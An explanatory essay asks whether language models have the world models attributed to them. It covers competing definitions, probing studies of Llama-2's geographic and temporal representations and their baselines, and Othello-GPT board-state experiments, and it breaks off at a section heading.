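# Do language models have access to the world models attributed to them?

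## What it means to say a language model has a world model

A language model is a computer program that has learned to predict how text continues by training on a very large body of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models with some further training in conversation. Researchers and users often credit these programs with a *world model*, an internal structure that represents the states of some domain and how they change, and that the program can use. The domain might be a board game, the streets of a city, the motion of planets or what other people believe. A *state* is the full condition of the domain at one moment, such as the position of every piece on a board.

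The idea of a world model comes from psychology. In 1943, Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism with a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head could try out several actions there and choose the best one before moving, as Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts. Early AI researchers wrote such models by hand. In the late 1960s, the program SHRDLU used a small built-in world of blocks to answer questions about objects on a table. Developers don't write a world model into a language model, so if it has one, it formed during training and an observer has to find it.

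Researchers disagree about whether language models have world models. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the AI company OpenAI, argues that a network that learns to predict the next word acquires "a compressed, abstract, usable representation" of the world behind the text. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati attributes language models' successes to approximate retrieval from a vast store of memorised text. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes both positions and cites a 2022 survey in which language researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in any non-trivial sense.

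Statements like Sutskever's are *attributions*, which are claims by an observer that a system has a certain representation or ability. An attribution may be true of the system, or it may only be the observer's way of making sense of the outputs. The observer needs some knowledge of how the system works internally to tell which.

### From text to a predicted token

A model handles text in *tokens*, which are whole words or fragments of words. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) give the example of GPT-4, which splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The older GPT-3 treats 940 as one token but 941 as two, "9" and "41", which partly explains why such models could make mistakes in arithmetic.

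Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers that also carries the token's position in the text. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In every layer a mechanism by the name of attention updates each token's vector with information from the tokens before it, weighted by relevance, and further calculations then transform each vector separately. In the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can bring information about "class" into the vector for "it". After the last layer the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

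P(next token | all the tokens so far)

After "The cat is on the", the token "mat" might get the highest probability. The program appends a likely token and repeats the process on the longer text.

A language model's parameters, or weights, determine how each layer transforms its vectors. They start out random, and during training an algorithm adjusts them to reduce the gap between the model's prediction and the token that came next. After training they stay fixed. *Activations* are the numbers the network computes internally while it processes an input, so they differ from one prompt to the next. A model that tracks a particular game of chess must therefore hold the current position in its activations, while anything it has learned about the rules in general is stored in its parameters.

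Nothing in this procedure refers to chess, but token prediction could still involve a model of a chessboard, depending on how training has organised the calculations. Millière and Buckner use the term "Redescription Fallacy" for the inference that a system built to predict tokens can do nothing else. A piano, for example, is a set of hammers striking strings, but it also produces harmony. The description of the training task therefore doesn't settle whether a language model has a model of the board.

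Fluent output does not settle whether a language model has a world model. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now usually called Blockhead, that holds intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in a gigantic store of prepared answers. Its behaviour matches an adult's, but most philosophers agree that it has no intelligence. Language models differ from Blockhead in that they produce sentences that appear nowhere in their training text. Still, the thought experiment shows that two systems can give the same answers by very different means, so a useful definition of "world model" has to specify what to look for inside the system.

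### Competing definitions

The term "world model" has no settled definition. Zhu's *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists several kinds of system that go by the name, including predictive models of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together. The term has also become a product category, and Ars Technica's *Simulating everything, sort of* (2026) covers systems companies are developing to simulate the physical world. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards, a world model is a component that takes the current state and an action and predicts the next state. Engineers build this component in deliberately, so its existence is not in doubt.

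For structures that nobody put in, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer the most exact definition. Let *w* be the actual condition of the world, and let α be the process of observation that turns it into an input, such as a camera or a person writing a review. The early layers of the network, f₁, turn that input into activations, and the later layers, f₂, turn the activations into an output. The activations contain a world model if there is a simplified description of the world, φ(w), and a way of reading the activations, g, such that

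g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

The equation means that what an observer reads from the activations matches a simplified description of the actual state of the world. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a living room, the input is the camera image, and the world model is the robot's position on a floor plan, which an observer can read from the activations. Real networks satisfy the equation only approximately.

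Both φ and g have to be simple. If g could be any function, it could compute the structure on its own, and an observer could attribute almost any structure to almost any network. In practice, g is usually a *probe*, a small predictor that researchers train to read a quantity from a network's activations.

Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model counts as *learned* only if no equally simple function could read it from the raw input. Counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough picture of geography, so a map found in the activations might only reflect patterns in the data. A world model counts as *emergent* only if it is not already part of the output. An internal record of whether a review is positive or negative would not qualify if the model's task is to label reviews that way. A world model counts as *causal* if some aspect of the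 output depends on it. Their example is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked the reviewer's mood. When the researchers fixed that neuron at zero, the network wrote negative continuations, and when they fixed it at one, it wrote positive ones. A world model may also be *local*, meaning that it holds for some inputs and not for others. Li and colleagues suspect that general-purpose systems have only local world models.

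Their definition covers states, and they leave the effects of actions to later work. Zhu accepts any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) requires a system's internal state to carry the consequences of actions, and explicitly excludes a state that only stores context. Suppose a network keeps an accurate record of a chess position but computes nothing about what a move would do. Even if everyone agreed on those facts, the network would have a world model by Zhu's standard, could have one by Li and colleagues', and would have none by the standard of *Latent State Design*.

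*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives a minimal definition of a world model as a representation that preserves the structure of a domain and on which the system's success depends. It also describes two stricter requirements that some researchers impose. The first is global coherence, meaning that the representation respects all the domain's constraints at once, which a patchwork of local rules of thumb would not do. The second is that the system can run the model "offline", detached from the immediate response, to simulate futures and weigh alternatives, much as Craik imagined. A network could fail both requirements and still have a world model in the minimal sense, which is one reason why a yes or no answer about whether a given system has one is so uninformative.

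### Instrumental and worldly knowledge

Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, distinguish two kinds of knowledge. They grant language models *instrumental knowledge*, which a system has if it can give true and relevant answers across a wide range of tasks. *Worldly knowledge* also requires using a world model. For example, someone has worldly knowledge that a ball balances on a box more easily than a box on a ball if they grasp this by using a model of how objects move and respond to forces. World models, in their sense, are structure-preserving and causal, like a physics engine.

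Yildirim and Paul gave GPT-4 the example ten times in each of two wordings. It answered correctly all ten times when the objects were called a ball and a box, but wrongly eight times out of ten when they were called a sphere and a cube, though the physical situation is the same. Yildirim and Paul suggest that the model may have compared how plausible the phrases were, based on which words tend to occur together, a method that works for common phrases but less well for rare ones.

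Twenty runs on a 2023 model are thin evidence, especially about later systems. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 had some usable structure for balance but accessed it only when the prompt used the words "ball" and "box", not "sphere" and "cube". Behaviour alone cannot show whether the structure was missing or just not accessed. Yildirim and Paul call it a "leap of faith" to suppose that language models recover causal models of the world, although they take experiments with the board game Othello to show that a model trained on prediction can do so in a small domain. For ordinary language, they expect language models to have only partial knowledge of the world, because detailed world models take a lot of computation and a coarse one is good enough for most text.

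Goddu, Noë and Thompson (2024), in *LLMs don’t know anything*, reject the idea that language models have knowledge. "The map does not know the way home", they write; the knowledge belongs to the people who make and use maps. They also deny that prediction could ever amount to causal understanding. Someone who repeatedly sees green, yellow and red light on a wall can predict the next colour without knowing that a traffic light outside produces the sequence, or what would change it.

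The objection conflates a claim about agency with a claim about causes. Whether a tool can know anything is a philosophical question that measuring activations will not settle. Experimenters can test the claim about causes by tampering with the traffic light, because a system that has only the sequence will then respond differently from one that also has a model of the sequence's source. The remark about maps also leaves a practical problem, which Mitchell raises too. A map helps only a user who can read it, so if a network contains a map, another part of the same network has to read it.

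### Four levels of access

A network can be related to a structure inside it in several ways, some stronger than others, and much of the confusion about world models comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

A representation is *decodable* if an outside probe can recover it from the activations, whether or not the network uses it. It is *used* if it helps cause the output, so that changing it changes the output in the predicted way. Millière and Buckner's survey illustrates this distinction with the phrase "The keys to the cabinet are", where the verb must agree with "keys". A probe may show that the activations carry the information "plural", but only an intervention can show that the model relies on it. When researchers erased such information, verb agreement suffered. A representation that is decodable but plays no part in the response under study is *inert*. A network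 may also use a representation that a given probe is too simple to find.

A representation is *deployable* if the system can use it for tasks other than the one in which it formed. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found models that encoded new meanings from the prompt in their activations but had trouble using those meanings in simple further tasks. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reports that a few worked examples in the prompt can overcome this difficulty, so a model that fails to use a representation under one prompt may still be able to use it under another.

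A representation is *reportable* if the model can state its content correctly because it has the representation. A correct statement alone is not enough, since language models have read millions of correct sentences about chess, cities and physics. A model can describe a domain correctly from that text while a separate structure, or none, guides what it does in the domain.

The literature has no agreed definition of *explicit access*, and even the word "explicit" is used in different senses. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) applies it to world models whose training centres on the outcomes of actions, and so classes language models as implicit world models, regardless of what they can report. Here, a system has explicit access to a representation when it uses the representation, can deploy it and can report it, though some authors would require less.

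### Two programs and four towns

A toy example illustrates the grades. Four towns lie at the corners of a square, with Ames in the north-west, Bell in the north-east, Cole in the south-west and Dunn in the south-east. Two towns are neighbours if they are on the same side of the square, so diagonally opposite towns are not. Two programs answer questions about which towns are neighbours. One has a table of five stored answers. The other has a map of the four towns' positions and a rule that two towns are neighbours if they are one step apart.

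| Are they neighbours? | Table program | Map program | Map program after Ames and Bell trade places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames and Bell | yes | yes | yes |
| Ames and Cole | yes | yes | no |
| Bell and Dunn | yes | yes | no |
| Ames and Dunn | no | no | yes |
| Bell and Cole | no | no | yes |
| Cole and Dunn | no entry | yes | yes |

Nobody could tell the programs apart by their answers to the five listed questions, but asking about the unlisted pair, Cole and Dunn, would distinguish them. Editing what each program stores would also distinguish them. Swapping the positions of Ames and Bell in the map changes four answers together, and they stay consistent with one another, whereas editing one line of the table changes one answer.

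An observer who already knows that the towns form a square could still draw the map from the table. The table shows that Ames and Dunn are not neighbours, so they must be at opposite corners, and the observer can then place the other towns, up to a rotation or reflection. But the observer has done the geometry, and the program still has no answer for Cole and Dunn. Li and colleagues insist on a simple g to avoid crediting the program with this kind of work by the observer.

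Suppose the table program also had a file listing the four positions but never opened it. A probe would read the layout perfectly from the file, but swapping Ames and Bell there would not change the program's output.

The map program uses its map, but only the routine for finding neighbours reads it. The program cannot work out which town lies south of Ames, although the positions in the map determine the answer, so the map is not deployable until a programmer writes another routine. The map is not reportable either. The programmer could add a line that prints "The towns form a square", and the sentence would be true, but the program would still print it if someone moved the towns into a row.

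### The inference that inflates estimates

People who overestimate a language model often reason in two steps. They first infer from its good answers about a domain that it has a world model of that domain. They then infer that it can do whatever a person with that world model could do.

Good answers don't establish that a language model has a world model if something else could have produced them. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe perfectly by looking up move sequences in a table, without having anything worth calling a model of the game. A language model might likewise answer correctly because it has memorised test questions or relies on statistical patterns that happen to coincide with the right answer. A higher score on the same kind of question does little to rule out these possibilities, just as testing the program on more sequences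 from its table would never reveal that it was using one. Questions that a model using these methods would get wrong are much better at ruling them out, as are interventions on the model's activations.

A language model may have a real world model and still lack the abilities a person would have with it. In people these abilities tend to come together. Someone who knows a town well enough to give directions can usually also plan a detour, sketch the streets and notice that a proposed route is impossible, so one of these abilities is fair evidence of the rest. A network may have one without the others, because its world model may be local or serve only a single task.

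The computer scientist Jacob Andreas, whose scheme Mitchell describes, ranks world models by the questions they can answer. A map of the solar system ranks above a lookup table. It shows which planet is closest to the Sun, but not where Mercury will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, gives tomorrow's positions. Working out how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier requires a simulator that includes gravity. Someone who finds a real map in a network but expects the network to answer questions that require a simulator has overestimated it.

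A bad answer doesn't show that a system lacks a world model, either. Millière and Buckner stress in their survey that a system can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. If someone types "Coal" instead of "Cole", the map program returns an error even though the typo hasn't changed its map.

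## Coordinates and dates decoded from Llama-2

The best-known attempt to find a world model inside a general-purpose language model is Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They ran the names of tens of thousands of places through Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta, and trained probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations. When they plotted the predictions, a recognisable map of the world appeared. They also trained probes to predict when historical figures died and when songs came out.

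"Language Models Represent Space and Time" uses six datasets, three of places and three of dates. The largest has 39,585 cities, lakes, buildings and other places around the world, all with at least 5,000 Wikipedia page views over three years, so the model had probably read about them. Two more cover 29,997 places in the United States and 19,838 in New York City. The other three contain 37,539 historical figures with their years of death, 31,321 songs, films and books with their release dates, and 28,389 New York Times headlines from 2010 to 2020.

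### How a linear probe works

Gurnee and Tegmark passed each name through the model, usually with no other text, and saved the activations at the name's last token in every layer. In the smallest Llama-2 model, one layer's activations for one token are 4,096 numbers, a₁ to a₄₀₉₆. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

predicted latitude = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆a₄₀₉₆

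The weights are the same for every place, and another set of weights gives the longitude. To find them, the researchers take a training set of places whose true coordinates they know and choose the weights that minimise

(sum of squared errors) + λ × (sum of squared weights)

The second term penalises large weights because they would let the probe fit chance patterns in the training places. This method is called ridge regression. The researchers then freeze the weights and use the probe to predict the coordinates of places outside the training set.

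The usual score is R², which compares the probe's squared errors with those from guessing the average every time. If the test places lie at latitudes 10 and 50, guessing the average, 30, gives squared errors of 400 + 400 = 800. A probe that predicts 15 and 45 has squared errors of 25 + 25 = 50, so its R² is 1 − 50/800, or about 0.94. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that does worse than guessing the average scores below zero.

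Gurnee and Tegmark obtained these scores from a layer 60 per cent of the way through each model:

| Model (parameters) | World | United States | New York City | Historical figures | Songs, films, books | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7 billion | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Llama-2, 13 billion | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Llama-2, 70 billion | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

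The scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Nonlinear probes barely improved on the linear ones. Adding a question about the place's latitude and longitude to the prompt also made little difference, so the information is in the activations even without the question. But putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores noticeably.

### "Literal world models"

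The abstract of the first version concluded that language models learn "not merely superficial statistics, but literal world models". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *muddles about models*, wrote that he had little doubt about the results but sharply disagreed with the argument, because "correlations aren't causal, semantic models". By then the paper had 1.6 million views on X.

In a revised version, Gurnee and Tegmark called their evidence "preliminary" and credited the models only with "basic ingredients of a world model". They added that representations of space and time are not in themselves a dynamic causal world model. The scores in the table above did not change between the two versions. The final abstract, published at the ICLR conference in 2024, drops the word "preliminary" but keeps the phrase about basic ingredients. It also changes the opening question. The first version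 asked whether models learn superficial statistics or a world model, and the final one replaces the world model with "more coherent and grounded representations that reflect the real world".

The weaker wording fits the evidence better because even a perfect set of coordinates describes only where things are, like the map of the solar system that Andreas ranks below an orrery.

### Whose geometry is it?

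A high R² shows that location can be decoded, but not that the network uses it, or even that the network has arranged the places in space.

Gurnee and Tegmark explain the second problem themselves. Suppose the network has one number for each country, which is 1 for places in that country and 0 for all others. These numbers don't encode where any country is. A probe can still give the French number a weight of 46 and the Japanese number a weight of 36, roughly the latitudes of the two countries, and so put every French town at 46 degrees north. The geometry of the resulting impressive-looking map comes from the coordinates in the probe's training data.

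A probe could score very well just by placing every location at the average coordinates of its country. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, calculated that this gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than the probe achieved on even the largest Llama-2 model. Within countries, the predictions of the probe on the 7-billion-parameter model correlated with the true positions at only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. The activations contain more information about position within countries than these correlations suggest. When Barenholtz removed everything predictable from country membership and trained a new probe on the rest, the correlations rose to 0.55 and 0.53. The original probe presumably captured less of this information because differences between countries account for nearly all of the error it was trained to minimise.

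To test the country explanation, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when training the probe and then predicted the locations of places in that country. They measured *proximity error*, which for each place is the share of other places whose predicted locations are closer to its true location than its own predicted location is. Random predictions would score 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out. Leaving out a century of historical figures raised it only from 0.115 to 0.119, but leaving out a borough of New York raised it from 0.262 to 0.433, which is close to random. The probe tended to put a missing country in the right direction but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark call this "weak evidence" that the model itself represents relative position.

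Leaving out a country is a weak test partly because its neighbours are still in the training data. If Belgian towns have activations similar to those of French and Dutch towns, the probe will place them near France and the Netherlands, whatever the reason for the similarity. Barenholtz left out whole continents instead, and every R² for coordinates fell below zero, including −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude with Llama-2. This is a severe test, since a probe trained without Oceania has to extrapolate far beyond its training range. With whole periods of history left out, the R² for year of death with Llama-2 was small but still positive, at 0.19.

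A low score is also ambiguous, because the probe may have missed information that the model contains. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a study that compared three decoding methods with direct interventions in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, all three methods failed to decode the answer, yet adding a vector to the activations steered the model's output. The poor map of New York may therefore be due to limits of the probe as well as the model.

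### Control tasks and untrained networks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of a score is the probe's own work. They were studying probes that predict a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of an earlier language model, ELMo. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They define *selectivity* as

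selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Their linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on real parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on random tags, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3 per cent on the real task, but also 92.8 per cent on the random tags. Its selectivity was only 4.5 points, so its success reveals much less about ELMo.

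A useful control for Llama-2's map would move whole countries to random positions, rather than give each place name its own random coordinates. Each name appears only once, so memorising random coordinates would not help a probe with new names. If a probe scored 0.90 on the real map and 0.88 on the map with countries moved, the selectivity of 0.02 would suggest that it relied mostly on country membership. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies the same idea to steps in a chain of reasoning. Its probes could have relied on a step's position in the chain, so one of its controls gives all steps at the same position the same random label.

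*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines but criticises control tasks because giving each word a random tag makes the task unnatural, and the ideal solution is pure memorisation. In real English, "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, while in the control task it always has the same tag.

Another baseline is the probe's accuracy on a network with the same design and random weights. Such a network has learned nothing about language, but its activations still depend on the input tokens, and a probe can use that. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) cites earlier work in which probes reached high accuracy on random networks. The difference in accuracy between the trained and untrained networks measures what training contributed. It can't show whether that contribution is a map or only a record of which words go together,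 since the untrained network has neither.

### Maps from word counts

People write about nearby places together and use similar words for them, so text contains information about geography. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, used newspaper articles to calculate how similar the contexts of each pair of the 50 largest US cities were, then arranged the cities so that similar ones lay close together. The positions correlated with real latitudes and longitudes and were about as good as people's estimates. Gatti and colleagues (2022) point out in *Spatial Representations without Spatial Computations* that this method could not distinguish the real map from one with north and south reversed. A probe doesn't have this problem because its training data include the true coordinates.

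Gurnee and Tegmark noted that such work covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. Barenholtz therefore repeated their analysis on the same lists of places and historical figures, but replaced Llama-2's activations with *static word embeddings*. These give each word one fixed vector, calculated from the words that occur near it in a large body of text. The vector for "Caspian Sea" is the average of the vectors for "Caspian" and "Sea", and no network processes the name.

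Averages of this kind don't distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Barenholtz also tried Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate fixed vector for each Wikipedia article and so for each place or person. The table gives the scores on the 5,984 test places and 4,707 test figures that have such a vector. Pythia is another family of language models.

| Source of the vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, figures |
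|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors, averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec word vectors, averaged | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

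Some of the clues to location in the word vectors have little to do with maps. The vectors for places further east are closer to those for British spellings such as "organising", and the vectors for places further west are closer to those for words like "purdue" and "baylor", the names of American universities.

Static vectors match Llama-2 almost exactly on dates, but on places Llama-2's median error is less than a third of theirs. The comparison also favors the article vectors, which come with the right place already identified and were trained on Wikipedia, the source of the datasets. Llama-2 has to infer from a name alone which place it refers to. Barenholtz concludes only that decoding accuracy can't distinguish a world model from word associations, not that language models lack world models. The largest model in the comparison has 7 billion parameters, so bigger models might have a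 clearer advantage.

How much credit Llama-2 deserves depends on the choice of baseline. Garg suggests reading each score as a fraction of the distance between a floor, which simple inputs can already reach, and a ceiling, which is the most that the full input allows:

(probe's R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Llama-2's score of 0.89 for latitude is 79 per cent of the way from the floor set by averaged GloVe vectors to the ceiling of 1, and 48 per cent of the way if the article vectors set the floor. Garg also re-examined four well-known probing studies, including the one on geography, against a floor computed from the input text. Garg found that some of their claims held up, while the text largely explained others.

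Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, give a mathematical reason why word counts produce maps. Let Pᵢ and Pⱼ be the frequencies of two place names, and Pᵢⱼ the probability that they occur near each other in text. Their main assumption is that

Pᵢⱼ = Pᵢ × Pⱼ × C(distance between i and j)

so that, apart from how common each name is, only distance matters. For evenly spaced places, they prove that the numbers in the word vectors then rise and fall in waves across the map. Long waves are the strongest, and a linear probe can combine a few of them to recover approximate coordinates. The same reasoning explains why the months form a circle in many models. The circle even survived when Karkada and colleagues deleted all counts of months occurring near other months, because words like "ski" and "beach" also carry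 information about the season.

The model could still use a map built from word counts to answer questions about distance, just as a sailor can use a chart compiled from travellers' reports. Karkada and colleagues themselves stress that models use the geometry of their representations, for example in arithmetic.

### Do models use the coordinates?

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons whose weights line up with the directions their probes had found. In the 7-billion-parameter model, they fixed one "time neuron" at a range of values while the model completed statements that a famous song, film or book "was written in 19". The predicted next digit changed in all three cases. Switching off a "space neuron" made the model worse at predicting "Europe" after phrases such as "one of the oldest cities in". Gurnee and Tegmark call the existence of such neurons very strong evidence that the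 model uses spatial and temporal features. These results are reasonable evidence that the model uses something related to date and region, but predicting "Europe" requires only information about which region a place belongs to, not its position on a map.

Asking whether Cairo is further north than Jerusalem is a better test, because the model must compare two coordinates. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) found directions in the activations that predict the birth years and other quantities a model states, but left open whether they also matter for comparisons. *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2024) tested this on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, using only people and places whose values the model could state correctly. With the best of ten prompts, the model correctly answered about 75 per cent of yes-or-no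 questions comparing birth or death years, but only 56 per cent of those comparing latitudes, barely better than guessing. Yet a probe could decode all three quantities with an R² above 0.8.

El-Shangiti and colleagues then edited the activations, as researchers have also done with Othello models. They pushed the activations for the second name along the direction that best predicted its value. When the value was a year, this changed the model's answers far more often than a push in a random direction did, but for latitude the difference was much smaller. Their measure counts any changed answer, even one that changes the wrong way, so the result for years doesn't quite show that the model reads the edited date correctly. The model could state latitudes and a probe could decode them, but this information hardly helped the model in a simple comparison. A model that could write out both latitudes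 first might do better, because it could then compare the numbers in its own text.

Newer models also give coarse answers about coordinates. *GPSBench* (2026) reports that models match coordinates to countries with good accuracy, but every model tested scored below 25 per cent on cities. In 80.4 per cent of the city errors, the model still had the right country. This resembles what Barenholtz found in the activations, although similar errors don't prove that the answers come from the representation the probes read.

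Other experiments concern locations and distances described in the prompt. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) decoded the positions of objects from text and intervened on them, and they regard the results as evidence for a spatial world model. In *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching*, De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 2, a small model from Google, a sentence saying that a British town is "near the city of". They then inserted the activations from that sentence while the model processed a version with a distance such as "two hundred miles". Replacing the activations at the end of the number strongly affected which city the model predicted, especially for long distances. The authors consider these results preliminary. The experiment shows that the stated distance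 influences the answer, but it doesn't test whether the model computes distance from the towns' coordinates.

*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) tested models on spatial reasoning tasks. Probes reached an R² of at most 0.40, and replacing activations in the middle layers reliably shifted the answers, so the models did use the spatial information. But the representations were fragile, differed from task to task and were "weakly integrated into decision-making", so they were hardly deployable. The training tasks may be part of the reason. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained models on seven geometric tasks with the coordinates of 5,075 cities. Training on several tasks together led models towards similar maps, but when Park later added new cities, some tasks prevented the models from fitting them into the existing map.

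*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports the widest gap between decoding and performance. Its test items give a series of movements and ask whether they lead back to the starting point. A probe identified the end position from the activations of Emu3, a model trained on images as well as text, with an accuracy of 0.904, yet Emu3 answered only 12 to 18 per cent of the same items correctly. The paper attributes the failure to how the model accesses or reads out the position, not to a missing representation. But random guesses on a yes-or-no question would be right about half the time, so Emu3's much lower score suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. If so, the gap reflects trouble following the test's format more than a lack of access to the position.

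## Othello as a board that can be read and edited

The experiments on Llama-2 showed that researchers could read locations from the activations, but gave only weak evidence that the model uses them. A board game allows a better test, because researchers know the exact state after every move and can calculate which moves would be legal if the state were different. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from Othello games, then looked for a representation of the board in its activations and tried to change it.

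In Othello, two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who owns a square. To find the legal moves, a person would normally replay the game and look at the board.

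### Learning from lists of moves

Othello-GPT has 8 layers, about 25 million parameters and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. It started with random weights, and its training data included neither the rules nor any indication that the tokens stood for squares on a grid. Li and colleagues trained one version on championship games drawn from a collection of about 140,000, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves.

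On new games, the move the network rated most likely was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time after training on random games, and 5.17 per cent of the time after training on championship games. For an untrained network, the figure was 93.29 per cent. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues removed every game that opens with C5, a quarter of all possible games, and trained another network on the rest. Its error rate was only 0.02 per cent, so it can't have relied on remembering whole games.

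These figures cover only the network's top choice. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) added up the probability that Othello-GPT gives to all illegal moves. The total rose during the game, reaching 7.1 per cent by move 58. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including Llama-2 and Mistral, and got error rates below 0.1 per cent with the full set of random games. When the models had to generate two moves in a row, the rates rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent. A network that correctly updated its board after its own first move should generate the second almost as accurately, so this increase is some evidence that the board is not fully reliable.

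### Reading the board

Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Some were linear, like the probes for latitude and longitude, and others were small neural networks with a hidden layer. The table gives the lowest error rate each kind of probe reached in any layer of the model. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about half the time.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
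|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board in an essentially nonlinear form. Melanie Mitchell explains in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* why this evidence was unconvincing at first. If the activations held only a compressed list of the moves, a powerful enough nonlinear probe could work out the board from that list, so its success would not show that Othello-GPT had done so. The results for the untrained network partly answer this objection, since its activations also carry information about the moves and the nonlinear probe still got a quarter of the squares wrong. But training might have made the list of moves easier to decode without producing a representation of the board.

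Neel Nanda then reported in a write-up of a personal project, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, that linear probes work after all if the discs are labelled differently. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the current player and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Linear probes were 99.6 per cent accurate with these labels, compared with 75.0 per cent for black and white.

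A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let *m* be 1 for the current player's discs and −1 for the opponent's, and let *t* be 1 when the current player is Black and −1 when it is White. Then

colour = m × t

where 1 means black and −1 means white. If the activations contain *m* and *t*, a linear probe can compute only a weighted sum of them:

w₁m + w₂t + b

To identify black discs, this sum would have to be positive when *m* and *t* are both 1 or both −1, and negative when they differ. But the sums for the two black cases add up to 2b, and so do the sums for the two white cases, so 2b would have to be both positive and negative. A linear probe therefore can't recover the colours, even though the activations determine them. It can still identify empty squares, and since about half the squares are empty, doing that and guessing the colour of the rest would give an accuracy of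 about 75 per cent. A probe with a hidden layer can multiply *m* by *t*, so it needs to do much less computation than Mitchell feared.

To test how much of the board a probe could get from the moves alone, Garg built a predictor that uses which player placed each disc but ignores all changes of colour. It got 80 per cent of squares right, which is better than the linear probe for black and white. For "mine" and "yours", the predictor scored 81 per cent, and the linear probe closed 92 per cent of the gap between that and a perfect score. This is good evidence that the network computes the changes of colour, which the list of moves doesn't contain.

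### The observer's choice of words

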